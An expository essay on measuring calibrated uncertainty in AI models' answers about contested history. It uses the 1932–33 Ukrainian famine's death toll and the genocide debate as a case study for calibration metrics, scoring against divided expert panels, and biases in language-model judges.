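# Calibrated uncertainty in language model answers about contested history

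## What makes a historical fact contested, and what an assistant can be unsure about

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it, with further training to answer questions. Some of the questions people ask these assistants about the past have no answer that every historian would accept. Ideally, an assistant would be as sure of each statement as the evidence allows. This is usually called calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. For example, about 80% of the claims an assistant makes at 80% confidence should be true. A weather forecaster can check this against the next day's weather, but for much of history the only available check is the judgement of specialists, who work from incomplete records and sometimes disagree.

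A contested fact is a claim about the past that specialists dispute, or one that they accept but a state or political movement denies. The questions of how many people died in the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 and whether it was genocide raise almost every difficulty with contested facts.

### The famine and its death toll

From late 1929 the Soviet government under Joseph Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms and took grain from them by quota, which was called procurement. Harvests fell, the state kept taking grain, and starvation peaked in early 1933. Ukrainians call the famine the Holodomor, roughly "extermination by hunger".

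Demographers measure a famine by its excess deaths, the deaths that occurred minus those that would have occurred without it. *Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses* (Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues, 2020) estimates that there were 3.94 million excess deaths in Soviet Ukraine in 1932–34 (133 per thousand inhabitants) and 3.32 million in Russia (32 per thousand). Earlier estimates for Ukraine range from 2.6 to 5 million. *Towards a Decentred History* (Andriewsky, 2015) reviewed three decades of scholarship and found that historians and demographers were beginning to settle on 2.5 to 4.0 million.

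Several of the much larger numbers in circulation count something other than excess deaths in Ukraine. Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues (2015), in *Demography of a Man-Made Human Catastrophe*, estimate 4.5 million losses, made up of 3.9 million excess deaths and 0.6 million lost births, meaning births the famine prevented. Ukraine's security service announced a loss of 10 million in 2009. Andriewsky explains that this total combines the same 3.9 million deaths with 6.1 million lost births, a figure that assumes the very high birth rate of the 1920s would have continued. Demographers reject that assumption. The often-quoted seven million is an estimate for the whole Soviet Union. Wolowyna (2013), in *Demographic Research of the Holodomor*, complains that such conceptual confusion makes the published figures hard to compare. Someone who hears "ten million" from one source and "four million"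 from another may conclude that experts disagree widely about how many people died, even though the two sources agree on the number of deaths.

Even the careful estimate of 3.94 million excess deaths is a reconstruction, and it is less exact than it looks. Levchuk and colleagues rebuild the population year by year, adding births and net migration, subtracting deaths, and correcting for villages that officials reclassified as towns. From the total deaths, they then subtract the number expected at the mortality rates of 1931 and 1935. They have to correct the data for every term, because clerks missed many births and deaths at the height of the famine and registered migration only in towns.

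### Intent, and the word "genocide"

According to Andriewsky, historians of Ukraine largely agree that people died because the Party leadership set unrealistic grain quotas and confiscated food. They disagree about whether the special measures of the winter of 1932–33 were aimed at Ukrainians as such. Some specialists on the wider Soviet Union do not share this view of the causes. The historian Mark Tauger still considers weather, plant disease and insects the main causes. In *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, Tauger accuses the economist Natalya Naumenko of basing her statistics on "invalid and incorrect evidence".

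*Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2006) makes the most detailed case against the view that the starvation was deliberate. It describes a real grain shortage, caused by bad weather and reckless policy, and a brutal government that still made concessions. The government cut the grain collection plan for Ukraine's peasants from 5.83 to 3.77 million tons. Between February and July 1933 the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, issued 35 top-secret decisions sending small amounts of food to the countryside, mostly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Davies and Wheatcroft found no evidence, "either direct or indirect", that Stalin set out to starve the peasants, though they hold him guilty of a "crime of omission" for not seeking grain abroad.

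Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, accepts that without two bad harvests there would have been no general famine. He adds that while people starved, the state exported 1.8 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed more than five million people for a year, and stopped peasants from fleeing Ukraine and the North Caucasus. He disagrees with Davies and Wheatcroft partly over the word "intent". On his reading, they count an act as intentional starvation only if its sole aim was to kill. English courts have let a jury infer intention when death was a natural consequence of an act and the defendant foresaw it, and by that test exporting grain during a famine could count as intentional starvation.

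Newer statistical work has shifted the argument over causes. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces with the same weather and equally urban populations, those with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates. They estimated that an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per thousand people than one with no Ukrainians, when mortality in a normal year was about 21 per thousand. Grain output did not explain the deaths, and the pattern also held outside Ukraine. The state also took more grain from provinces with a larger share of Ukrainians than from equally productive provinces with a smaller share. Nobody recorded deaths by ethnicity, so Markevich and colleagues infer who died from where they died, but checks in smaller districts gave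 the same result. This is strong evidence that policy was biased, but weaker evidence of the purpose of the bias. *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, which tests the same hypothesis, reports evidence consistent with a regime that targeted Ukrainians to control grain, "rather than an intent to exterminate" them.

Whether that amounts to genocide depends on the definition. The 1948 UN Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Reading it strictly, Ellman would vote "not guilty", or possibly "not proven", on the charge concerning Ukrainians as a whole, because each of Stalin's acts also has a non-genocidal explanation. Some scholars, and one judgment of the international tribunal for Rwanda, accept a looser test, which requires only that the offender knew or should have known that the act would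 destroy part of the group. Ellman finds Stalin guilty by that test, but points out that it would also make the Atlantic slave trade and many other episodes genocides. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word, used a still broader definition. In a 1953 essay he called the Soviet treatment of Ukraine a classic case, including the assault on the churches and the intellectuals as well as the famine.

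### Five ways to be contested

The famine question, then, is several questions, and they are uncertain for different reasons.

Sometimes the evidence is missing. Record-keeping broke down in Ukraine in 1933, so an exact count of deaths is impossible. The evidence for Kazakhstan is even worse. Perhaps 1 to 1.5 million people died there in the same years, but Markevich and colleagues left it out of their study because no reliable mortality data survive.

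Evidence can also conflict. The Soviet censuses of 1937 and 1939 imply incompatible numbers of surviving Ukrainians, so a demographer has to decide which to believe. Ellman reports that the 1926 census counted 61% of people in the Kuban, a region of the North Caucasus, as Ukrainian, while the 1920 census counted 80% of people in the Kuban–Black Sea province as Russian. The boundaries differ somewhat, and people may have described themselves differently in the two censuses.

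Historians may agree on what happened but differ over why, as they do about the roles of weather, economic policy and hostility to Ukrainians in the famine. They also disagree about why Soviet officials, who planned early in 1933 to deport two million people, had cut the target to 550,000 by July. Davies and Wheatcroft attribute the cut to reluctant regional officials and to disasters such as the deaths of deportees at Nazino in Siberia. Ellman replies that the Politburo called off mass deportations on 10 May, months before the main report on Nazino, and suggests that starvation had become a cheaper way to remove the same people. His dates weaken the Nazino explanation but do not prove his own.

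In other disputes, historians agree on the facts but disagree about a name or a moral judgement. Two historians could agree on every death and decree of the 1932–33 famine and still disagree about whether it was "genocide". The same is true of the secret police's "Polish operation" of 1937–38, which led to about 111,000 death sentences. Ellman thinks it might well meet the UN definition of genocide, but no court has ruled on it.

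Finally, historians may agree on a fact that a state or movement denies. The Soviet Union suppressed public mention of the famine for half a century, when its existence was contested only in this sense. Stalin likewise blamed Nazi Germany for the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn, which he had authorised.

Historians disagree about what to call the famine, but they agree that millions died. An assistant that answers the whole famine question with "historians disagree" is partly right, but it is badly wrong to imply that the deaths are in dispute. This error is false balance, which means presenting a well-supported account and a poorly supported one as equals.

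### How historians grade evidence

Historians consider more than the number of sources for and against a claim. They ask how close each source is to the event, who had a reason to distort it, whether the witnesses are independent, and what gaps in the record mean.

A document written at the time by someone in a position to know is usually more reliable than a later recollection, but it can still be dishonest. Soviet officials inflated the harvest figures published at the time because good harvests made collectivisation look successful. Markevich and colleagues therefore use a secret report that planners prepared for the highest officials, which gave the share of each harvest that the state had taken. Dividing the grain collected by that share gives the size of the harvest. For Ukraine in 1932, they report that the state collected 4.2 million tons from a harvest of 9.1 million, a share of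 about 46%.

Motive is also a reason to trust the 1937 census more than the 1939 one. The 1937 compilers risked their lives by reporting their figure, whereas the 1939 figure pleased the compilers' superiors. Wolowyna, Plokhy and colleagues report in *Regional variations of 1932–34 famine losses in Ukraine* that after the 1937 census exposed huge population losses, the government declared it defective and executed or exiled its organisers. They estimate that the 1939 census overstated Ukraine's population by 2.6%, partly because officials spread 383,600 records of prisoners held elsewhere over the rural areas of five Ukrainian provinces.

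Agreement between independent sources supports a claim more strongly than repetition by related ones. In 1988 the historian James Mace, working for a US government commission with no access to Soviet archives, pieced together an account from Soviet newspapers, Western diplomats and journalists, and survivors. He concluded that Stalin had known of the starvation by late 1932 and that the authorities had tried to stop the hungry from travelling in search of food. Many documents later found in the archives confirmed the first conclusion, and a directive of 22 January 1933, which Andriewsky says Stalin himself signed, confirmed the second. By contrast, the figure of 3.9 million excess deaths appears in publications by Rudnytskyi, Wolowyna and Levchuk, but these come from overlapping members of one research team and use the same reconstruction, so they are much closer to one source than to three.

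The absence of a document is the hardest evidence to weigh. No one has found an order from Stalin to create a famine in Ukraine. Ellman answers that a missing document does not prove that nothing happened, since the Katyn massacre would have been just as real if the papers on it had burned. Both sides have a point. Finding no order is evidence that Stalin didn't give one, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely an order was to be written down, survive and come to light. If that chance was 80%, finding nothing should cut the odds that he gave one to a fifth of what they were. If it was 20%, the odds should fall by only a fifth. These percentages are invented, but the disagreement is over how much of Stalin's decision-making was recorded in documents that historians can now read. Davies and Wheatcroft also have an argument that does not rest on the missing order. In March 1933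 the head of the Party in Ukraine wrote to Stalin asking urgently for more grain, which would be odd if Stalin was known to want the peasants starved.

### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model does none of this weighing by default. It learns by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Given some text, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After the words "the number of people who died was about", it might put 40% on one figure and 25% on another. Those probabilities reflect how such sentences tend to continue in the training text, so a number that a thousand websites copied from one press release can outweigh a number that demographers defend. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers and reward the answers that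 human raters or automatic graders prefer. This stage shapes how the model behaves in conversation, including how readily it hedges.

The software writes a reply by picking one token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the reply is complete. This process, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same question can produce an answer of 3.5 million one day and 3.9 million the next. A reader who sees only one answer can't see the alternatives. Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they search for documents and add them to the text before the model answers, so that its predictions depend on those pages as well as on its training. Retrieval can supply facts the model never learned, but also one-sided claims from sources such as press releases.

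### The model's doubt and the field's doubt

An answer can be uncertain for two reasons. Model uncertainty comes from information the model lacks, though specialists may have it. Field uncertainty remains among the specialists themselves because evidence is missing, conflicting or open to several readings. An assistant can express the first with "I am not sure" and the second with "historians are not sure", and either statement can be true without the other.

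| | Specialists largely agree | Specialists are divided or lack evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has it right and is sure** | Millions died in Ukraine | The verdict on genocide depends on intent and on the definition |
| **The model is unsure** | The date of the directive that stopped peasants from leaving | Whether more people died in blacklisted villages |

The date in the lower left is 22 January 1933. A model that can't recall it should report that, because describing the date as disputed would mislead the user. The lower right concerns blacklisted villages, which the authorities cut off from trade and stripped of food as punishment. The historian Heorhii Papakin believes that blacklisting and mortality were closely associated, but Stephen Wheatcroft has used district figures to challenge this. A model could easily have no information about this dispute, in which case its own ignorance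 would be added to that of the historians.

A search may settle the model's doubt in seconds, whereas settling the field's doubt requires a new archive or a better method, and sometimes no research can settle it. Even a numerical range is ambiguous until the assistant says where it comes from. "Between 2.5 and 4 million" may be the spread of expert estimates, or it may reflect the model's imprecise recall of a number.

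Model uncertainty probably matters most for the kind of question that contested history raises. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of models' historical ability and found that performance collapsed when the questions could not have appeared in the training text, when the questions moved from Western to global history, and when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one from a list. A user asking about Ukraine in 1933 wants a written answer, often on a point that English-language sources cover thinly.

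"Historians are not sure" is also a factual claim about the state of a literature, and an assistant can get it wrong. It may treat a settled matter as open, or present one school's view as the consensus. Readers can check what historians have concluded about whether the famine was genocide, and on what grounds, so they can judge an assistant's calibration on this question without first answering it themselves.

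## Measuring calibration, with and without an agreed answer

To measure calibration, an evaluator collects many statements from a model, notes how confident the model was in each, and checks which were true. The evaluator usually gets the confidence by asking the model for a number along with its answer, which researchers call verbalized confidence. The alternative is to read the probabilities the model computes internally, but companies often don't give outsiders access to those.

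### When the answers are known

Suppose a model answers 200 history questions that have known answers. On 100 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 70 right. On the other 100 it states 60% and gets 55 right.

The simplest measure is signed overconfidence:

Overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

This model's average confidence is 75%, and it got 125 of the 200 questions right, or 62.5%, so its overconfidence is 12.5 percentage points. A negative result would mean underconfidence, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model had got 80 right in the 60% group, its average confidence and accuracy would both have been 75% and its overconfidence would have been zero, although both of its stated confidence levels would have been wrong by 20 points.

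Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and measuring the gap in each:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confₖ − accₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number, and confₖ and accₖ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. For the 200 questions this gives ½ × |0.90 − 0.70| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.125. The result depends on the choice of bins, since errors can still cancel within a wide one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten equal bins and added an eleventh for answers given at exactly 100%, so that claims of complete certainty are measured separately.

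The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the first group averages (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36, so the second group averages (55 × 0.16 + 45 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.25. A model that always said 50% would also score 0.25, however many answers it got right, so by this measure the tested model's confidence figures were no better than a constant 50%.

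ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, chose the Brier score as their main measure because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. If a model believes that its answer has probability q of being right and reports p, its expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. The squaring is essential. If the score were the plain gap between p and the outcome, a model with a 70% belief would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggeration would pay. This property also makes proper scoring rules useful as rewards in training.

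### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If the model above had assigned 62.5% confidence to all 200 answers, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have told from its confidence which answers to check. An assistant that ends every answer about the past with the same mild caution has this problem.

Another model also gets 125 questions right, but its stated confidence varies. It gets 95 right out of 100 questions at 95% confidence, and 30 right out of the other 100 at 30% confidence. Its ECE is also zero, but a user could rely on the first group of answers and look up the second. Its Brier score is 0.129, compared with 0.234 for the model whose confidence is always 62.5%. Within a group of answers that share one stated confidence p and have accuracy a, the Brier score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is the squared calibration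 error. The second, averaged across groups, shrinks as the model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is why the two models' scores differ.

Statisticians call this ability discrimination and often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used AUROC to measure how well small models' stated confidence separated their right grading decisions from their wrong ones, in a system that passes low-confidence decisions to a larger model. A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, the original model in the example scores 0.58, and the model that says 95% or 30% scores 0.85. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving all of them would leave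 it unchanged but ruin the calibration. An evaluator therefore needs to report both AUROC and calibration.

### When historians disagree

All of these measures require known correct answers. Suppose instead that historians on a panel disagree about which of three explanations of an event is correct, with 60% choosing the first, 30% the second and 10% the third. One model gives the explanations probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. Another gives 60%, 30% and 10%, matching the panel.

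With several options, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2. Machine learning evaluators usually take the majority's choice as the right answer. The 95/4/1 model then scores 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.01² = 0.004, and the model that matched the panel scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. If evaluators instead treat each historian's choice in turn as the right answer and average the results, the model that matched the panel gets the better score.

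| Model's probabilities | Scored against the majority view | Scored against the full split |
|---|---|---|
| 95 / 4 / 1 | 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

No model can score below 0.54 against this panel, because the panel's disagreement adds that much to any score. The other 0.20 is the penalty for exaggerating.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed the same effect in real data. It used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A perfect predictor of how the 100 people divided had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label, while an ordinary trained classifier had 0.14 and so looked better calibrated. The perfect predictor always put the majority's choice first, so its accuracy was 100%, and ECE counted its lower confidence as an error.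 Baan and colleagues proposed comparing the model's probabilities directly with the human split on each question, for example by halving the sum of the absolute differences. That distance is 0.35 for the 95/4/1 model above and zero for the other model.

ECE itself needs only a small repair. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, replaces the accuracy in each bin with the average probability that the labels assign:

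SMECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confₖ − labelₖ|

When every label is either right or wrong, the soft error is the same as ordinary ECE. Leznik tested the soft error in a simulation where the true probabilities were known. A model that reported those probabilities exactly had a soft error of zero. When Leznik rounded the same labels to yes or no, the model's ordinary ECE was 0.115 whether the sample had 500 cases or 10,000, so a larger survey would not remove the error caused by rounding.

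Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that majority labels also mislead people who try to correct a model's confidence. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's internal scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Engineers choose the number that best fits a set of examples, which normally have majority labels.

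Tao and colleagues started with an artificial problem that had two clear groups of points and an ambiguous one, on which 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. Temperature scaling appeared to improve calibration when measured against majority labels, cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.25% to 1.11%. But the error rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' split, because fitting to majority labels had made the classifier more confident where people disagreed.

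They then ran eight tests, using two classifiers on each of four datasets: small photographs with about 51 human labels each, the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, and two collections of skin images. On the sentence pairs, one classifier's error against the annotators' split was 27.8% before correction and 10.6% after ordinary temperature scaling. A more flexible correction fitted to the majority labels did slightly worse, at 11.6%. Fitting the same flexible method to the full split reduced the error to 2.6%, so the choice of target mattered much more than the sophistication of the method. Across the eight tests, the error after fitting to the full split was 55% to 87% lower than after ordinary temperature scaling.

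One of their results could make such work affordable for history. In all eight tests, fitting a temperature to one randomly chosen annotator's label per example came within 0.6 percentage points of fitting it to the full split among annotators. A project might therefore put each of several hundred questions to one historian, picked at random from a broad pool, and still learn how far to lower a model's confidence overall, though not how historians divide on any particular question.

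The evidence comes from classifiers choosing among fixed labels, and most of the human annotators were not experts. For the skin images, Tao and colleagues simulated the doctors' disagreements from published agreement rates. The mathematical argument about targets carries over to history, but the size of the improvement may not.

### Expert opinion as a target

The main objection is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. Ten historians might each think an explanation is 60% likely and all vote for it, which makes the share 100%. The share also depends on who is on the panel. Historians of Ukraine and specialists on the wider Soviet Union differ over what caused the famine of 1932–33, so a panel with more of either group would divide differently on the same evidence. Experts' views are also not independent, since several experts may rely on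 the same reconstruction or archive.

It also matters how good expert judgement is. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building automatic graders from the judgements of expert panels, reviews the psychology of expertise. The research it cites finds that expert intuition is reliable in fields with stable regularities, where practitioners get regular feedback, and that it tends to fail in long-range political prediction. Historians seldom get such feedback. The opening of the Soviet archives was an exception, and it confirmed much of what James Mace had inferred about the famine without them. Historians also argue from documents that others can check, so findings about intuition apply to them only in part.

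One reply is to specify what the number means. "About 60% of specialists favour this explanation" is a claim about specialists, so the right way to check it is to survey them. Tao and colleagues similarly defend their measure as the overconfidence a user would see when comparing the model's answer with one randomly drawn human label. This works if the assistant presents the figure as a share of opinion, but not if it says that the explanation is "60% likely".

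Another reply is to ask the historians for probabilities instead of votes. The ten who each thought the explanation 60% likely would then produce a target of 60%, which Leznik's measure can use. This deals with the gap between votes and beliefs, but a badly chosen panel or a shared mistake would still distort the result.

The objection has less force when historians agree on the facts and dispute only whether a word such as "genocide" applies, because no new document would prove one side right. The best answer to such a question may be to report how opinion divides, and on what grounds. For a question of fact, such as whether Stalin gave a particular order, the objection holds, and an evaluator should treat the panel's view as evidence about the answer rather than as the answer.

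Some miscalibration can be detected without an answer key or a panel. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 10% to half of a set of events and 70% to the other half, an average of 40%. If another forecaster, known to be calibrated, assigns 50% to every event, the model must be miscalibrated, and this is clear before anyone learns the outcomes. Kong and colleagues turned such contradictions into a correction method. They used models that had not yet had post-training, which tend to be less accurate but better calibrated, to correct post-trained assistants. This cut ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice tests. The method assumes that the reference model is calibrated, or at least better calibrated, on the questions at hand, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish that for disputed history. The check would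 also miss an error that both models had learned.

For the same reason, a panel of models can't replace a panel of historians. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combined several language models into a jury and used only their answers to estimate how far to trust each one. The jury was right 76.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 99.1%. Its members gave the same wrong answer more often than independent errors would produce. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses nine models from American and Chinese laboratories to rate political positions. It points out that the models share much of their training text, so an evaluator has to test whether their views are diverse.

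### Ranges for death tolls

The natural answer to a question about a death toll is a range. If a model gives 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the true value. The proportion that do is called the coverage. Coverage alone is easy to fake, because a model could reach exactly 90% by answering "between zero and a billion" nine times and giving an obviously wrong range the tenth time.

The Winkler score therefore charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from L to U it is

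(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the interval)

where α is the permitted rate of misses, 0.1 for a 90% interval. The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value, and lower scores are better. Suppose that excess deaths in Soviet Ukraine really were 3.94 million. An interval of 3.5 to 4.5 million scores 1.0, and an uninformative one of 1 to 10 million scores 9.0. An interval of 2.5 to 3.5 million is as narrow as the first, but it misses by 0.44 million and scores 1.0 + 20 × 0.44 = 9.8.

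Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, applied both measures to rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and found that models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. They corrected this with a conformal method. They measured how far the true values fell outside the intervals on 500 questions with known answers, and widened every new interval by enough to have covered 99% of those cases. On another 500 questions, the widened intervals contained the answer close to 99% of the time.

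The guarantee behind this method holds only if the new questions are like the old ones. Disputed death tolls often have poorer records than settled ones, which is why many are disputed. A margin learned from well-documented events would probably be too small for the famine in Kazakhstan.

The figure of 3.94 million is also an estimate, so scoring intervals against it would penalize some justified uncertainty. Michael and colleagues offer a way around this with a test called LifeEval. They gave models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked for a guess at the age of death and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They scored that probability against the one implied by US life tables rather than against an individual's actual age at death. For a famine, demographers could each state how likely they think various death tolls are. The evaluator would average these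 distributions and check whether an assistant's 90% interval contains about 90% of the combined distribution.

The question also has to fix the quantity, since a narrow range around 4.5 million is a good answer only if lost births count.

### Agreement across languages

An assistant may give one account of an event in English and another in Russian. When such answers differ in substance, this is cross-lingual inconsistency, and an evaluator can measure it without knowing which account is right. A common statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which treats each language as a separate rater:

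κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance can change how a high rate of agreement should be interpreted. Suppose a model labels 100 claims as "settled" or "disputed" in two languages, and the labels match on 80 of them. If it labels 90% of the claims "settled" in each language, chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), and kappa is slightly negative, at −0.11. Despite the 80% agreement, the labels give no evidence that the model recognises the same disputes in both languages.

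Kappa works on categories, but Baan and colleagues' distance can compare answers given as probabilities. If a model assigns three explanations probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in English but 20%, 30% and 50% in Russian, 40 percentage points have moved from the first explanation to the third.

*When Languages Disagree* (2026) shows that a model can be consistent across languages without being accurate. The model it tested judged answers to the same questions in many languages. Its agreement across languages was highest, with a kappa of 0.55, on a test where it was right only 56% of the time. On another test it was right 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. A model that repeated one government's version of events in every language would have a perfect kappa of 1, whether or not that version was true.

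### Language models as judges

In the examples so far, the answer is a number or a category. In practice, models answer questions about history in paragraphs, and someone has to judge whether a phrase like "most historians now accept" was justified and whether the answer gave a fringe view too much room. Historians' time is expensive, so evaluators often have another language model grade the answers.

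The worst problem here is that such judges can mark answers down for expressing doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had already marked as right or wrong and inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the content. The judges were given a reference answer, but Llama-3-8B, a small model, still accepted 95% of one set of correct answers in their plain form and only 48% once they were hedged. The larger Llama-3-70B fell only from 95% to 92%. Human graders went by whether the content was correct. An evaluator who used the smaller judge to compare assistants on contested history would favour the ones that did not express their uncertainty.

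Better models have reduced this kind of bias but not removed it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers sound more assertive and found this shifted an ordinary judge's verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points, though one way of prompting the judge held the shift to 2 points or less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on recent judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance explains, compared with 8.7 for the much older GPT-4o.

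Judges' preferences about length are a particular worry, because an answer that sets out several historians' positions tends to be longer than one that picks a side. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some judges preferred padded answers while Claude preferred shorter ones, so the choice of judge could decide which style of answer wins.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting did not reliably improve verdicts for this reason, and it gives a formula for the effect. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, the formula gives 81.6%, barely better than one judge.

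Judge models are also inconsistent across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether judges gave the same verdict on parallel material in different languages. The best kappa it reports was 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades, both from GPT-4o. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that most used a single judge model and that researchers tended to trust it too much. A drop in an assistant's score from English to Ukrainian may therefore come partly from the judge.

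Checking the judge against human experts can work as a safeguard. Goldfarb and colleagues had experts work out written standards for AI answers about the news, then built a judge to apply them. On neutrality, its verdicts matched the experts' consensus well (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). But when the experts could not agree on an item, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. That produces clean labels for training a judge, but it discards the disagreement that a test of calibration on contested history needs. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) compared ways of choosing a judge when raters have good reasons to differ. It found that the usual method, which reduces their ratings to one correct label per item, can select a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than the one other methods would choose.

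## How well models know when they may be wrong

Language models have some ability to recognise their own mistakes. When a model states its confidence as a number, answers it rates at 90% tend to be right more often than those it rates at 60%. But these ratings are often too high, especially on hard questions. Most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers, so it concerns model uncertainty rather than field uncertainty. This still matters for contested history, because an assistant can only warn the user to check a date if it can tell that its memory of the date is unreliable.

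### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of English questions. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

That average combines errors in opposite directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got only 58.6% right. They were also overconfident when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

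LifeEval, in which models guess a person's age at death, shows the effect most clearly because only the difficulty changes. When the guess had to fall within one year of the true age, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their real chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their real chance was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by only 46.

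The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds too weakly to difficulty. A model that states 75% whatever the question will be overconfident on every test where it scores below 75% and underconfident on every test where it scores above. The 9-point average therefore depends partly on the mix of questions, and a harder mix would have increased it.

Models differ greatly in how well they adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a question. On LifeEval, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did this much better than ordinary chat models. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew as the questions got harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence kept pace with difficulty and 1 means that it hardly responded. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3,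 a small chat model from 2024, scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged 79.8%, but its guesses had a 53.0% chance of being right.

LifeEval probably overstates how well reasoning models would handle history. A model can work out a life expectancy step by step, and it may have seen the official life tables in training, but no such table exists for the causes of a famine.

A numerical test can miss uncertainty that a model expresses in words. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 answers in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. Chat models chose a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval answers, so the difference between 85% and 87% from such a model probably means little.

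ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tests 15 models, the newest from early 2026, on 200 questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Someone who picked answers at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect to score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

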